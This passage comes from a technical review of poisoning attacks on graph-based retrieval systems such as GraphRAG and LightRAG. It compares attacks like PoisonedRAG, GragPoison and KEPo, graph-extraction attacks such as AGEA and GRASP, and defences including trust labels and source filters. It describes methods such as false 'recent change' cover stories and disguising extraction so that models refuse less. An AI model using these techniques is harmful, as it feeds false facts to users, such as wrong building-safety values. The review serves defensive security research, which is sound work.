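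These rates are much higher than those for the KG-RAG attack, but this attack also used much more poison. MetaQA, a set of questions about films, uses a graph with 134,741 genuine triples, and the researchers added 252,145 false ones, so nearly two thirds of the resulting graph was false. Copied entities probably account for most of the additions, since a copy of Oslo in the toy graph would add 41 relations. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the number of additions as small. Their basic system also retrieves everything connected to the question instead of a ranked selection, so it could not leave the poison out, and it retrieved some for every question.

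The MetaQA results are separated by the number of steps in each question, unlike the results for the KG-RAG attack. The share of spoilt answers rose from 94.7 per cent for one-step questions to 95.1 for two steps and 95.8 for three. An increase makes sense because longer chains have more places where something can go wrong. But nearly every one-step answer was already spoilt, so the share could not have risen much further.

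Wang and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers on MetaQA by type. In 56.6 per cent, the model gave the correct fact together with a false one, as when it added "comedy" to a film's true genres, drama and thriller. Another 24.7 per cent were entirely wrong, and in 18.7 per cent the model declined to answer. The poison spoilt 94.7 per cent of the answers that had been right before. If these shares hold for those answers, the model still gave the correct fact for about 59 per cent of all the questions it had previously answered correctly, even though false triples outnumbered true ones by almost two to one.

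## Whether graph attacks do better on equal terms

An attacker who can add a fixed amount of text to a collection can write a false answer to each question, as PoisonedRAG does, or poison relations that several questions share, as GragPoison does. GragPoison inserts a false alternative to the true relation, claims that the facts have recently changed, and adds supporting relations that raise the false one's rank. Liang and colleagues found GragPoison much more effective than PoisonedRAG against graph systems. A comparison from November 2026 found PoisonedRAG more effective, though by a smaller margin.

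### Two attacks on the same building regulations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, compared the two approaches on one LightRAG system with the same documents, questions and scoring. The documents were the UK government's guidance on meeting the building regulations and the accompanying manual. LightRAG turned them into 850 chunks, 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations.

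The test has 150 questions, of which 120 have numerical answers, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. For each question the attacker wants one particular false value. The thesis registered ten hypotheses on 4 October 2026, before the first attack, with a test for each. Three of them concern how well the attacks work:

- With five passages per question, the text attack succeeds on more than 10 per cent of questions.
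- Its success rises as the budget grows from one passage to three to five.
- At the same budget, the graph attack succeeds more often than the text attack.

The others cover damage to untargeted questions, a defence, the severity and direction of errors, and the confidence of wrong answers. A dated amendment added the third hypothesis above to a group of seven main tests, which must meet a stricter threshold because there are several of them.

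The text attack follows PoisonedRAG. Each passage joins the question to a paragraph that states the false value in the style of an official provision. The graph attack adapts GragPoison. It picks an entity that appears in more than one part of the guidance, such as hot water, and attaches a false relation about where a rule applies. Its passages contain neither the question nor a story about a recent change. Both attacks get five passages per question. The attacker could not build graph poison for seven questions, which count as failures.

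He split the questions into two halves of 75, kept questions about the same provision in the same half, and poisoned one half at a time in a separate copy of the index. He ran each question three times. An answer counts as a success for the attacker only if it contains the attacker's value and none of the correct values, and is not a refusal. The attacker wins a question by succeeding in at least two of the three runs. A looser measure, disruption, requires only that the correct values are missing.

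| Measure | Text attack | Graph attack |
|---|---|---|
| Questions won, out of 150 | 33 | 22 |
| Questions only this attack won | 20 | 9 |
| Answers with the attacker's value, by fold | 21.8% / 26.7% | 17.6% / 17.4% |
| Answers missing the correct value, by fold | 60.0% / 62.2% | 52.3% / 50.2% |

In the last two rows, the text attack's rates cover all 150 questions, while the graph attack's leave out the seven without graph poison.

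The first two hypotheses held. The third failed, and the difference favoured the text attack, 20 to 9. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the text attack would occur about 3 per cent of the time, which is above the 0.7 per cent threshold for the strictest of the main tests. The result therefore counts against a large advantage for this graph attack, but it doesn't firmly establish that the text attack is better.

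The graph attack disrupted answers less often than the text attack, by about ten percentage points, although the thesis describes the rates as about equal. When the correct value was missing, the attacker's value replaced it in about 40 per cent of cases under the text attack and 34 per cent under the graph attack. Answers cited nearly all five poisoned passages under either attack, so retrieval doesn't explain these differences.

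One count of incorrect answers in the thesis is hard to reconcile with its reported attack success rates. A table on the tone of the answers lists only 16 incorrect answers in a poisoned run with no defense, but the lowest success rate reported for either main attack works out to 24 successes, and every success should also be an incorrect answer. Some successes may have been counted as partly correct.

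### How equal the terms were

Both the "text" attack and the "graph" attack added ordinary documents, which LightRAG stored as passages and also turned into entities and relations. The text attack added more relations to the graph than the graph attack did, 7,186 against 6,416. The experiment therefore compares two ways of writing poisoned documents, either of which can reach the model through the graph or as a passage.

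Two choices probably favoured the text attack. First, the thesis screened that attack's passages with the same scorer that later judged the answers, and rejected any that lacked the attacker's exact value. It describes no such check for the graph attack. Second, the scorer checked for a particular number, which suits the text attack better because the graph attack made claims about where a rule applies instead of stating a contradictory number.

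The other choice was to leave out the account of a recent change, which GragPoison uses as a cover story for its false relation, so that the comparison would isolate the effect of targeting the graph. When Liang and colleagues left it out, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 18.3 points across four question sets, and by 32.9 points on cyber-security. But the text attack kept the copy of the question that helps its passages get retrieved.

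The thesis also contains a rough test of how the graph affects the text attack. In LightRAG's "naive" mode, which searches passages without using the graph, correct answers to the 75 targeted questions fell from 65 to 53 (71 per cent) after poisoning. With graph search on, the correct value was missing from 60 per cent of answers from the same poisoned index, so at most 40 per cent can have been correct. The same poison seems to have done far more damage when the system used the graph.

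In the earlier tests of PoisonedRAG, by contrast, ordinary RAG suffered more. The amount of true text may explain the difference. He's settings allowed 20 passages in the context, so five poisoned ones could not fill it. He warns that the run without the graph is not a matched baseline, because each question was asked only once and the scoring differed. Even so, a gap of at least 30 points is hard to explain by the number of runs, and a matched repeat would need few resources.

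### Whether sharing helped

Sharing could help the graph attack because poison written for one question may also affect another. If an attacker targeted two questions that both depend on Tarn Group, the company in the toy graph, there would be ten false passages about the company instead of five. He looked for this effect in two ways.

The registered analysis covered 39 questions that share a provision with another question. The graph attack won 11 of these and the text attack won 9, the only one of these comparisons in which the graph attack won more. But two questions can share a provision without sharing the entity that the attack exploits. A later analysis therefore split the 143 questions that both attacks could target by whether another target in the same fold shared the attacked entity.

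| Questions | Number | Won by text attack | Won by graph attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked entity shared with another target | 60 | 11 (18%) | 9 (15%) |
| Attacked entity not shared | 83 | 20 (24%) | 13 (16%) |

The graph attack trailed the text attack by 3.3 points on the shared entities and by 8.4 on the others. The gap was smaller on the shared entities because the text attack did worse there. The graph attack succeeded at almost the same rate in both groups, so the smaller gap doesn't show that sharing helps it.

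Those questions may be harder to attack, because an entity that comes up throughout the guidance, such as hot water, probably has more true text around it. If so, sharing might have helped the graph attack just enough to cancel the extra difficulty, or it might have had no effect. The experiment did not assign sharing at random, so the counts fit both explanations.

The comparisons are also too small to be conclusive. The two attacks had different outcomes on only ten of the 60 shared-entity questions, six in favour of the text attack and four in favour of the graph attack. If one of those six had gone the other way, the attacks would have tied at ten successes each. The graph attack would have needed to win nine of the ten to show an advantage at the usual 5 per cent level. The 95 per cent interval for the 5.1-point difference runs from −8.9 to +19.2, so sharing could be a moderate disadvantage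 or a large benefit.

The main attraction of a shared relation is that one false fact can spoil the answers to questions the attacker never wrote text for. The experiment did not test this either, since the thesis measured damage to untargeted questions only for the text attack. Accuracy on those questions fell by 4 points, with 13 answers changing from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, which is inconclusive. Because every targeted question had its own five passages, the graph attack also couldn't benefit from needing less text.

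### GragPoison in other hands

Chen and colleagues ran GragPoison as a baseline for their own attack, KEPo, which invents a history leading from the true fact to the false one. The table gives success rates in per cent on MuSiQue, which both teams used.

| System | PoisonedRAG, Liang and colleagues | GragPoison, Liang and colleagues | PoisonedRAG, Chen and colleagues | GragPoison, Chen and colleagues |
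|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-GraphRAG | 60.2 | 92.5 | 53.6 | 80.2 |
| LightRAG | 59.6 | 89.3 | 47.6 | 76.3 |

Chen and colleagues' figures are for local search. When another laboratory reran the tests on MuSiQue, GragPoison scored 12 to 13 points lower but kept most of its lead over PoisonedRAG. The lead fell from 32 points to 27 on nano-GraphRAG and from 30 to 29 on LightRAG.

GragPoison's lead was small or absent in some tests. With nano-GraphRAG's local search, it led by less than one point on the fiction set, 52.4 against 51.5 per cent. On the medical set it led by 13.5 points but succeeded on only 28.7 per cent of questions. With global search, both attacks averaged 10.7 per cent.

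The tests differed in more than their questions. Chen and colleagues rebuilt GragPoison from its description because they considered it closed source, although Liang and colleagues' paper links to public code. They gave it one poisoned text per question and PoisonedRAG five. In the original tests, GragPoison by default wrote three versions of each false relation and further text for five supporting entities. The scoring was also stricter, since an attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o found the attacker's chosen answer in the response and nothing that contradicted it. The rebuilding and the stricter scoring could lower GragPoison's score for reasons unrelated to graphs, while the uneven number of texts makes its lead on MuSiQue more impressive.

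The same paper includes a fairer comparison with CorruptRAG, an attack on ordinary RAG that also used one text per question. The table gives success rates averaged over the three question sets. The last column is for a version of KEPo that adds false links between the texts written for different questions.

| System | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo | KEPo with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-GraphRAG, local search | 54.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
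| nano-GraphRAG, global search | 18.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| LightRAG, local search | 57.8 | 49.1 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| LightRAG, global search | 42.3 | 36.9 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| Ordinary RAG | 79.9 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.8 |

CorruptRAG had a higher average than GragPoison on every graph system, which agrees with He's result. KEPo beat both, so an attack designed for graphs can do better than a false passage when both use the same number of texts. But KEPo in its basic form attacks each question separately, so sharing between questions can't explain its lead. Linking the texts added only 0.9 to 1.8 points on the graph systems, and one point on ordinary RAG, which has no graph.

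The invented history seems to matter most. When Chen and colleagues removed it, KEPo's success on the fiction set with LightRAG's local search fell from 63.3 to 36.6 per cent, about the same as PoisonedRAG's 36.8. They argue that the history ties the poison to true facts in the graph, but it may simply persuade the model that the true answer is out of date. Tests on ordinary RAG can't easily separate these explanations, because every attack there already succeeds about 80 per cent of the time and any benefit from the history would be hard to detect.

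### What success rates hide

An untargeted success rate includes ordinary errors. Suppose the system gets a share b of the questions wrong on clean data, and the attack spoils a share a of the rest. The reported rate is then

b + (1 − b)·a.

If the system gets b = 30 per cent of questions wrong without an attack, an attack that does nothing still scores 30 per cent. PoisonedRAG's 57.6 per cent on MuSiQue would then mean that it spoiled 39 per cent of the answers that had been right, and GragPoison's success rate of 89.2 per cent on the same question set would mean that it spoiled 85 per cent. Counting ordinary errors as successes therefore makes both attacks look more effective than they are and understates the difference between them.

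Liang and colleagues report a "clean accuracy" of 100 per cent, which measures whether the answers to untargeted questions stayed the same after the attack. A system that gave the same wrong answers before and after would still score 100 per cent, so this figure doesn't give us b.

The GragPoison paper's figures for PoisonedRAG raise another doubt. With GPT-4o writing the poison, PoisonedRAG's success rates on the four question sets are 57.6, 59.3, 58.9 and 68.4 per cent in both the table of untargeted attacks and the table of targeted ones. Both tables can be right only if every wrong answer on all four sets was the one the attacker chose. More likely, one set of results appears in both tables by mistake. If the figures come from untargeted attacks, the targeted comparison overstates PoisonedRAG's success. If they come from targeted attacks, the untargeted comparison understates it and makes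 GragPoison's lead look too large.

He's stricter rule avoids counting ordinary errors as successful attacks, but it misses another kind of harm. A third attack in the thesis added a forged amendment notice for each of three provisions. All 18 answers presented the false value as current, yet none counted as a success because each still mentioned the true value as the old requirement. In one answer, the system gave the correct 800 mm width for an escape stair but added that a 2026 amendment had raised it to 900 mm. GragPoison's usual cover story also presents the true fact as out of date. If the graph attack had used that story, it might have misled more readers while its measured success rate fell.

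Success rates also don't measure how believable the wrong answers are. In a later run of the text attack, He asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. It gave its highest rating to 134 answers to poisoned questions, and only 12 per cent of those were correct.

The choice of questions also matters. Liang and colleagues used labels in MuSiQue to build sets of questions that share relations. Each poisoned relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average when GPT-4o wrote the text. They acknowledge that this efficiency depends on finding shared relations, and an attacker targeting one particular question may find none.

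Even with these sets, GragPoison with GPT-4o used only 16 to 32 per cent less text per question than PoisonedRAG. The paper's introduction gives the saving as 68 per cent, but the largest saving in its results is 58 per cent, when the smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote the poison. In targeted attacks, where each question needs its own false answer, GragPoison used 12 to 13 per cent more text than PoisonedRAG on two of the four sets.

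### Old models and newer ones

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and other tests used PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A newer model might extract facts more reliably or detect contradictions more often.

The newer results show little sign of this. Chen and colleagues tested KEPo on LightRAG with three models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-14B) and the older Llama 3.1 8B. With local search, the success rates against Claude were within about one point of those against Llama on all three question sets. They did not repeat the test with GragPoison or PoisonedRAG, so it can't show whether newer models change which attack is better. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues used models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, but they placed false records directly in the graph.

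The runs in He's thesis used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the provider launched in September 2026. The success rates are much lower than in the older studies, but for the text attack most of the difference may come from the scoring. Disruption is closer to an untargeted success rate, and it reached 60 to 62 per cent for the text attack. Liang and colleagues reported 57 to 63 per cent for PoisonedRAG on LightRAG with a model about two years older. The graph attack's results differ much more, at 50 to 52 per cent in the thesis and 77 to 95 per cent in the original. Better models in general should have weakened both attacks, so the changes to GragPoison and the different questions are more likely reasons for the graph attack's drop.

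### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive test would control whether questions depend on the same relation. Researchers could write groups of four questions about invented companies, so that the model can't answer from memory. In half the groups, all four questions would depend on one relation, such as who owns Marlow Labs. In the other half, each question would depend on a different relation. Every group would get the same total number of poisoned words, and researchers would randomly choose whether those words stated four false answers (the text attack) or false relations (the graph attack). If sharing a relation helps the graph attack, it should do better relative to the text attack in the groups with a common relation than in the other groups.

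A fair comparison would need to run both attacks with and without the story about a recent change, because KEPo's results suggest that the story may matter more than the target. It would also need to run them with graph search on and off, using the same amount of context. If the graph attack still did better with graph search off, its wording would be the more likely cause. Building each index several times would keep differences in extraction from being mistaken for effects of the attack.

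The scoring should have separate categories for correct answers, the attacker's answer, other wrong answers, refusals, and answers that present the true fact as out of date. The comparison would also need baseline answers to the same questions from a clean index. A few extra questions that no poison targets, included in each group, would measure how far a false relation spreads.

In He's data, the two attacks had different outcomes on one in six shared-entity questions. If the graph attack really won 70 per cent of such cases, researchers would need about 40 of them for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. That would take about 240 questions with shared relations, four times as many as in the thesis. It would take more if a false relation tends to spoil all four questions in a group or none, because each group would then count as little more than one observation.

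## What an attacker must know and be able to change

In He's comparison, both attackers could add documents and knew the questions. Other attacks need very different access, and a high success rate means little if hardly anyone could get that access.

### What each attack needs

| Attack | Knows the questions | Reads the source text | Sees the graph | Knows the right answers | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
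| PoisonedRAG | Yes | No | No | No | Adds text |
| GragPoison | Yes | No | No, but it can help | Has to guess the true relations | Adds text |
| He, graph attack | Yes | Yes | In part | From the text | Adds text |
| Wen and colleagues, targeted attack | Yes | Yes | In theory no, in practice yes | From the text | Edits existing text |
| Wen and colleagues, universal attack | No | Yes | No | No | Edits existing text |
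| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | There is none | Yes | No | Adds triples |
| Tang and colleagues, cutting bridges | Yes | In part | The part retrieved for the question | No | Deletes triples |

The usual labels don't show how much an attacker can see or change. Liang et al. and Zhao et al. both describe a "black-box" attacker, but the attacker in Liang et al. sees nothing of the collection, while the one in Zhao et al. can read the entire graph and write to it.

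Most of the attacks start from questions the attacker already knows. An attacker can often guess what people will ask but not how they will word it. That may be enough for GragPoison, whose success rate fell by only about 2 per cent when Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each question five ways. Wording could matter more for the text attack in He's thesis, because its passages contain the exact question the system later receives. Real users would rarely use the same wording, which is another reason to think the comparison favoured that attack.

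### GragPoison with and without the graph

GragPoison's attacker normally sees only the questions and uses a language model to infer which entities and relations are needed to answer them. Liang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the relevant part of the graph for each question. The table gives the results on Microsoft GraphRAG.

| Question set, model writing the poison | Success rate, graph unknown / known | Tokens of poison per question, unknown / known |
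|---|---|---|
| Geography, GPT-4o | 76.1% / 81.1% | 104.7 / 88.4 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 75.8% / 83.5% | 133.0 / 112.6 |
| Cyber-security, GPT-4o | 96.4% / 98.2% | 116.5 / 81.1 |
| Geography, Llama | 58.7% / 81.7% | 74.8 / 53.3 |
| Medicine, Llama | 72.9% / 72.7% | 95.6 / 77.8 |
| Cyber-security, Llama | 96.9% / 92.0% | 103.8 / 68.0 |

Knowing the graph raised attack success by 2 to 8 points with GPT-4o. With the smaller Llama model, it raised success by 23 points on geography, made no difference on medicine and lowered success by 5 points on cyber-security. The paper describes higher success as the expected result of knowing the graph, but that holds in only four of the six comparisons. Knowing the graph more consistently reduced the amount of poison text, by 15 to 35 per cent, because the attacker could find more questions that share a relation. The attack on Llama may have been less successful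 on cyber-security because it used a third less poison text.

These gains are probably small because geography, medicine and malware are public knowledge, so GPT-4o can often fill in the missing link. But no model could guess from the question "In which city is the owner of Marlow Labs based?" that the owner is Tarn Group. GragPoison needs that name because its cover story states that the old relation no longer holds. In a private archive, the gap between knowing the graph and guessing it could be at least as wide as Llama's 23 points on geography.

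Liang and colleagues gave the attacker the graph in their later experiments so that wrong guesses about it wouldn't affect the results. The average loss of 18.3 points from leaving out the story of a recent change therefore applies to an attacker who already knew the graph. The rates for LightRAG and nano-GraphRAG also come later in the paper, so they may also apply to such an attacker.

### A substitute for the hidden graph

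Wen and colleagues' targeted attack requires centrality and community scores. An outsider could get these only by building a substitute graph from the same text, and the paper doesn't describe one. If the researchers took the scores from the graph they were attacking, their success rates of about 90 per cent apply to an attacker with a perfect substitute.

An attacker's reconstruction of the graph would be imperfect. LightRAG extracted more entities than Microsoft GraphRAG from the same documents. Even if its graph contained every entity in the smaller one, the overlap would be only 347/436 = 0.80 for the war article and 104/163 = 0.64 for *The Little Prince*. An attacker who picked the right software would do better, but would still have to guess the chunk size and the extracting model, and two runs with identical settings can produce different graphs.

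The attack might work even if the substitute graph matches the target's graph poorly, because the attacker uses the substitute only to choose a few chunks to rewrite. The sentence reporting that Tarn Group bought Marlow Labs is in the source however the graph is built, and almost any reasonable graph would lead the attacker to it. A simple test would be to choose the edits with a LightRAG graph and use them against Microsoft GraphRAG.

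Getting the text is the harder requirement. To build a substitute, the attacker has to read everything the victim's system indexed. This is easy when the source is a Wikipedia article, but anyone who can read and edit a company's whole archive is already an insider.

### Copying the graph by asking questions

An attacker who can't read the text may still be able to get the graph from the system. *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, ACL, July 2026) introduced AGEA, which reconstructs a hidden graph using only questions and the system's replies.

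AGEA ends every question with an instruction to list entities and relations in a fixed format. Software reads the list, and a language model then removes items that the reply doesn't support or that look out of place in the graph recovered so far. To choose the next question, AGEA calculates the novelty of each reply,

N = (new entities + new relations) / (all entities and relations listed).

When the average novelty of the last five replies drops below a threshold, AGEA asks a broad question to find new parts of the graph. Otherwise it usually asks about an entity it has already found, favouring entities that have many relations and that it has rarely asked about. It also asks some broad questions at random, at a rate that falls from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. With broad questions alone, it recovered only 11 per cent of the relations in a medical graph.

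The table shows how much of each graph the full method recovered.

| Source of the graph | Entities / relations in the graph | Queries | Recovered from Microsoft GraphRAG | Recovered from LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1,415 / 2,334 | 1,000 | 87% / 80% | 96% / 96% |
| Texts on agriculture | 1,705 / 1,878 | 1,000 | 85% / 84% | 88% / 87% |
| Twenty novels | 8,259 / 9,966 | 2,000 | 61% / 53% | 71% / 69% |

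Attacks with far fewer queries also worked. After 250 queries, AGEA had recovered 62 per cent of the entities and 47 per cent of the relations in the medical graph from Microsoft GraphRAG. An earlier study, *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), recovered just over 27 per cent of the entities in a different healthcare graph with the same number of queries.

AGEA recovered about 2.6 relations per query from the novels' graph, against 1.9 from the medical graph, so the lower share for the novels doesn't mean that large graphs resist extraction. At 2.6 per query, extracting half of the 22,751 relations in He's graph of building regulations would take about 4,300 queries. That many queries from one account would be conspicuous, but feasible for a patient attacker.

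The stolen copy also contains errors. Only 61 per cent of the relations that AGEA recorded from Microsoft GraphRAG's medical graph were really there, against 98 per cent for LightRAG. If R is the share of the true graph recovered and P is the share of the copy that is correct, the overlap between copy and original is

J = 1 / (1/R + 1/P − 1).

For relations in the medical graph, this gives 0.53 for Microsoft GraphRAG and 0.94 for LightRAG. The LightRAG copy would be an excellent substitute graph, perhaps better than one rebuilt from the source text. But it wouldn't include the community summaries, whose length the targeted word-edit attack uses.

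A poisoner rarely needs the whole graph. To target questions about Marlow Labs' owner, it would be enough to know the part of the graph around Tarn Group. *Graphs Don't Stay Secret* (2026) introduces GRASP, an attack that reconstructs only the immediate neighbourhood of a chosen entity. GRASP is designed for systems with safeguards, and it presents the extraction as ordinary relation processing so that the model is less likely to refuse.

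Keeping the graph secret is therefore weak protection on public subjects, where a capable attacker gains little from seeing it. Secrecy should matter more for private data, but only if the system's answers don't reveal the graph. Yang and colleagues did not test monitoring, query rewriting or filtered replies, and they acknowledge that a system that restricts output formats might leak less. The attacker must also be able to query the system, and outsiders often can't query a company's internal assistant.

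### Who can write to the source

All these attacks require a way to change the source. The attacker in He's paper can add a limited number of documents but can't alter those already indexed. He argues that this is realistic for building regulations, because organisations collect them from many sources and update the collections as amendments appear. A forged amendment could arrive by the same route as a genuine one.

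The attacker may not need to add much. When He's test used one poisoned passage per question instead of five, every answer still cited the passage. The attacker's value replaced the correct one in 16.0 per cent of answers in one half of the questions and 10.7 per cent in the other, and the correct value was missing from 40 and 34 per cent respectively. On the clean index, at most 16 per cent of answers in either half were not fully correct, so the first passage removed the correct value from at least 18 per cent of answers. Each later passage added only 4 to 8 points on average. Limiting how many documents one contributor can add would leave much of the damage in place.

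Public sources are easier to reach. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, though the site reserves some disputed ones for experienced accounts. On Wikidata, ordinary editors can change or remove individual facts on most entries, and only administrators can delete a whole entry. Zhao and colleagues limit the attacker to insertions, but a Wikidata attacker could remove the true end of a chain as well as add a false one.

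However, their experiments used Freebase, which Google shut down in 2016. Because nobody can edit it now, the tests show how the systems react to false triples, but not how easily an attacker could get those triples into a live graph.

### When the edit has to be there

Volunteers and automated tools undo many bad edits to public sources. But a system that builds its graph from a copy of a source can keep a false relation long after someone has corrected the page.

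Suppose a false edit stays on a page for a time L, and the system rebuilds its whole graph from the current text at intervals of T, with L shorter than T. An attacker who edits at a random moment has a chance of L/T of being in time for a rebuild. If the edit gets in, it stays until the next rebuild, a period of T. The average time the false relation spends in the graph is

(L/T) × T = L.

An attacker who knows when the graph is rebuilt can edit a page just before then, so that the false claim stays in the graph until the next rebuild. If editors correct the page after six hours and the graph is rebuilt every 30 days, a randomly timed edit has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting in, while a well-timed one causes wrong answers for a month. Rebuilding daily would cut that month to a day. It would not change the average time that a randomly timed edit spends in the graph, because more edits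 would get in but each would stay for less time.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of timing for the periodic Wikipedia snapshots that developers use to train language models. A graph built from such a snapshot has the same weakness.

How long a false triple lasts also depends on the system's design. A system that queries a public graph directly, without keeping a copy, is exposed only while the edit stands. Adding documents to an existing graph, as LightRAG does, can preserve the triple longer than a full rebuild would. If the operator adds the corrected page without removing what came from the earlier version, both relations remain, and the false one stays until someone removes it. Adding other documents may not weaken its effect, since Liang and colleagues report that GragPoison stayed effective as the collection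 grew.

The experiments don't provide a realistic value for L, because the researchers controlled the sources. Wen and colleagues tested their edits in their own collection, where no Wikipedia editor could revert them, and the study by He kept the poisoned documents in isolated copies of the index. A realistic estimate would require the edit histories of public sources, and evidence of actual attacks would have to come from the records of systems in use.

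## Whether poison can be detected or contained

A knowledge graph lets defenders make checks that a collection of documents doesn't. For example, two owners for one company appear as two edges from the same node, and each edge could carry a record of the document it came from. Most defences that researchers have tested make little use of this. They act on the source text, the construction of the graph, the search or the answer. Those that look for signs of falsehood have mostly failed.

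### Searching the source text

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and a perplexity filter flags passages with unusual scores. Liang and colleagues tested whether such a filter could tell GragPoison's passages from clean ones. When GPT-4o wrote the poison, the AUC was 0.53, hardly better than chance. When Llama wrote it, the AUC was 0.68, but a filter that caught 80 per cent of the poisoned passages also flagged 60 per cent of the clean ones.

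The paper names cl100k_base, from OpenAI's tiktoken library, as the model behind these perplexity scores. But cl100k_base is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities, so it isn't clear what computed the scores. The result is still believable, because perplexity measures only fluency, and a capable model writes the false sentence "Quill Holdings owns Marlow Labs" as fluently as the true one.

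Detectors also did badly on edited text. Wen and colleagues tried a perplexity filter and a language model that was given a few examples and classified each chunk as clean or poisoned. The filter's F1 score was 0.07 on the targeted edits and 0.04 on the universal edits, and the language model's was 0.13 and 0.11. A third detector, which compared the meaning of each chunk before and after editing, scored 0.07 on the universal edits. The detectors missed 88 to 96 per cent of the poisoned chunks.

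The low precision, between 5 and 14 per cent, is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of chunks that are poisoned, which is the precision a detector would get by flagging chunks at random. As described, the universal attack rewrites every chunk, so a detector run on the edited document would have no clean chunks to flag. The test must therefore have included clean text from outside that document, or the attack must have left some chunks unchanged.

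The third detector needs the original text, and an operator who has it can find every edit by comparing the two versions word by word. For a Wikipedia article, this would produce a short list of changed sentences to review, including honest edits. Wen and colleagues did not test this method. Comparing graphs before and after an update would work less well, because two graphs built from the same text can differ a lot. Neither comparison helps with a newly added document, which has no earlier version.

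### Labelling sources by trust

Liang and colleagues had more success by labelling the sources. They appended a sentence to each passage that rated its trustworthiness, 5 out of 5 for clean text and 3 out of 5 for poisoned text. GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2 to 45.7 per cent. If these are untargeted rates and the system got 30 per cent of the questions wrong without an attack, the share of right answers that the attack spoiled fell from 85 to 22 per cent, a larger drop than in the raw rates.

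However, the researchers knew which passages were poisoned and labelled them accordingly. The experiment shows how a language model responds to correct warnings, but it doesn't show how an operator would know which passages to flag. A real system would have to rate whole sources, such as a website or a department. It would then give a 5 to a poisoned edit on a trusted Wikipedia page, and some honest documents would get a 3. The paper doesn't report how the labels affect accuracy on questions where no passages are poisoned.

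The attacker in this test also didn't know about the labels. Because each label is a sentence in the text, an attacker who knew about them could end a poisoned passage with a fake 5 out of 5. Storing the score in a separate field that a document's text can't change would prevent this.

### Keeping track of sources in the graph

A document's label is useful later only if it is preserved when the graph is built. If an approved report lists Tarn Group as the owner of Marlow Labs and an unknown document lists Quill Holdings, the merged description of Marlow Labs may draw on both, so no single label fits it.

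Fei and colleagues propose a strict rule for this case, under which anything derived from several sources takes the lowest of their labels. The rule is safe, but one unapproved document that mentions Oslo would lower the label of Oslo's description and of every community summary written from it. An attacker could mention popular entities in harmless documents until most of the graph had a low label. Fei and colleagues applied the rule only to links that come without any source passage, so their experiments don't show how it would work on merged text. Keeping separate descriptions for approved and unapproved sources would avoid the problem but make the graph larger.

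Software could also look for conflicts before it stores a relation. *Write-Time Conflict Governance* (2026), which He cites, settles conflicts by comparing the relations' timestamps and the system's confidence in each. A conflict such as the two owners of Marlow Labs is easy to find once both are edges in the graph. But a rule that prefers newer facts could help GragPoison, whose cover story is that the old relation has lapsed. To recognize a conflict, the software must also know which relations allow only one value.

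### Filtering what the search returns

The simplest defence at the search stage is to reword the question. Rewording lowered GragPoison's success by 2.9 points on medicine and 1.5 on MuSiQue, but did not lower it on the other two sets. A reworded question still names Marlow Labs, so the search reaches the same entity and the same false relation. Wen and colleagues expect rewording to fail against their edits for the same reason, though they did not test it.

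He built a more ambitious defence for LightRAG, with three layers that can be switched on separately. The first is a source filter that reorders the passages the search has found. It scores each passage c for a question q as

S(c) = α·S_semantic(c, q) + β·S_trust(c) − γ·S_outlier(c).

S_semantic is LightRAG's usual similarity score. S_trust depends on a list of approved documents, each stored with a hash (a short code computed from the file, so that altering the file changes the code). S_trust is 2 for a passage from an approved document with a matching hash and −1 for a passage that the software can't trace to the list. S_outlier penalises near-duplicates and passages that only one of LightRAG's search methods found. The highest-scoring passages go to the model.

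The second layer checks numbers in the graph. He extracted 145 official values from the building regulations, each with its subject, unit and a comparison such as "at least". Before the model answers, the software removes any retrieved relation that contradicts one of these values. In the third layer, a small language model trained to judge whether one text supports another checks each sentence of the finished answer against the evidence it cites. If it can't confirm a sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

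He tested the combinations against the graph attack from his comparison, with 72 poisoned and 78 clean questions and three runs of each. The refusals in the table are for poisoned questions.

| Layers switched on | Attack success | Refused | Correct on poisoned questions | Correct on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
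| Number check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Source filter and number check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Source filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Number check and answer check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |

The source filter was the only layer that helped. It doubled the share of correct answers to poisoned questions without causing any refusals, and it did not check whether anything was false. In the run where He counted them, the search still found about 55 poisoned passages per question, but the filter excluded them all because their documents were not on its list of allowed documents. Liang and colleagues' labels also depended on knowing the source, but they left the poisoned passages in the model's input for it to weigh.

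The filter should have almost no effect on clean questions, because every approved passage gets the same trust score and their order hardly changes. In a separate test on the clean index, accuracy stayed the same, although the margin of error allows for a loss of up to 4.6 points. A variant that looked for outliers with a different graph search lost 32 points, presumably because it penalised many good passages for appearing in only one set of results.

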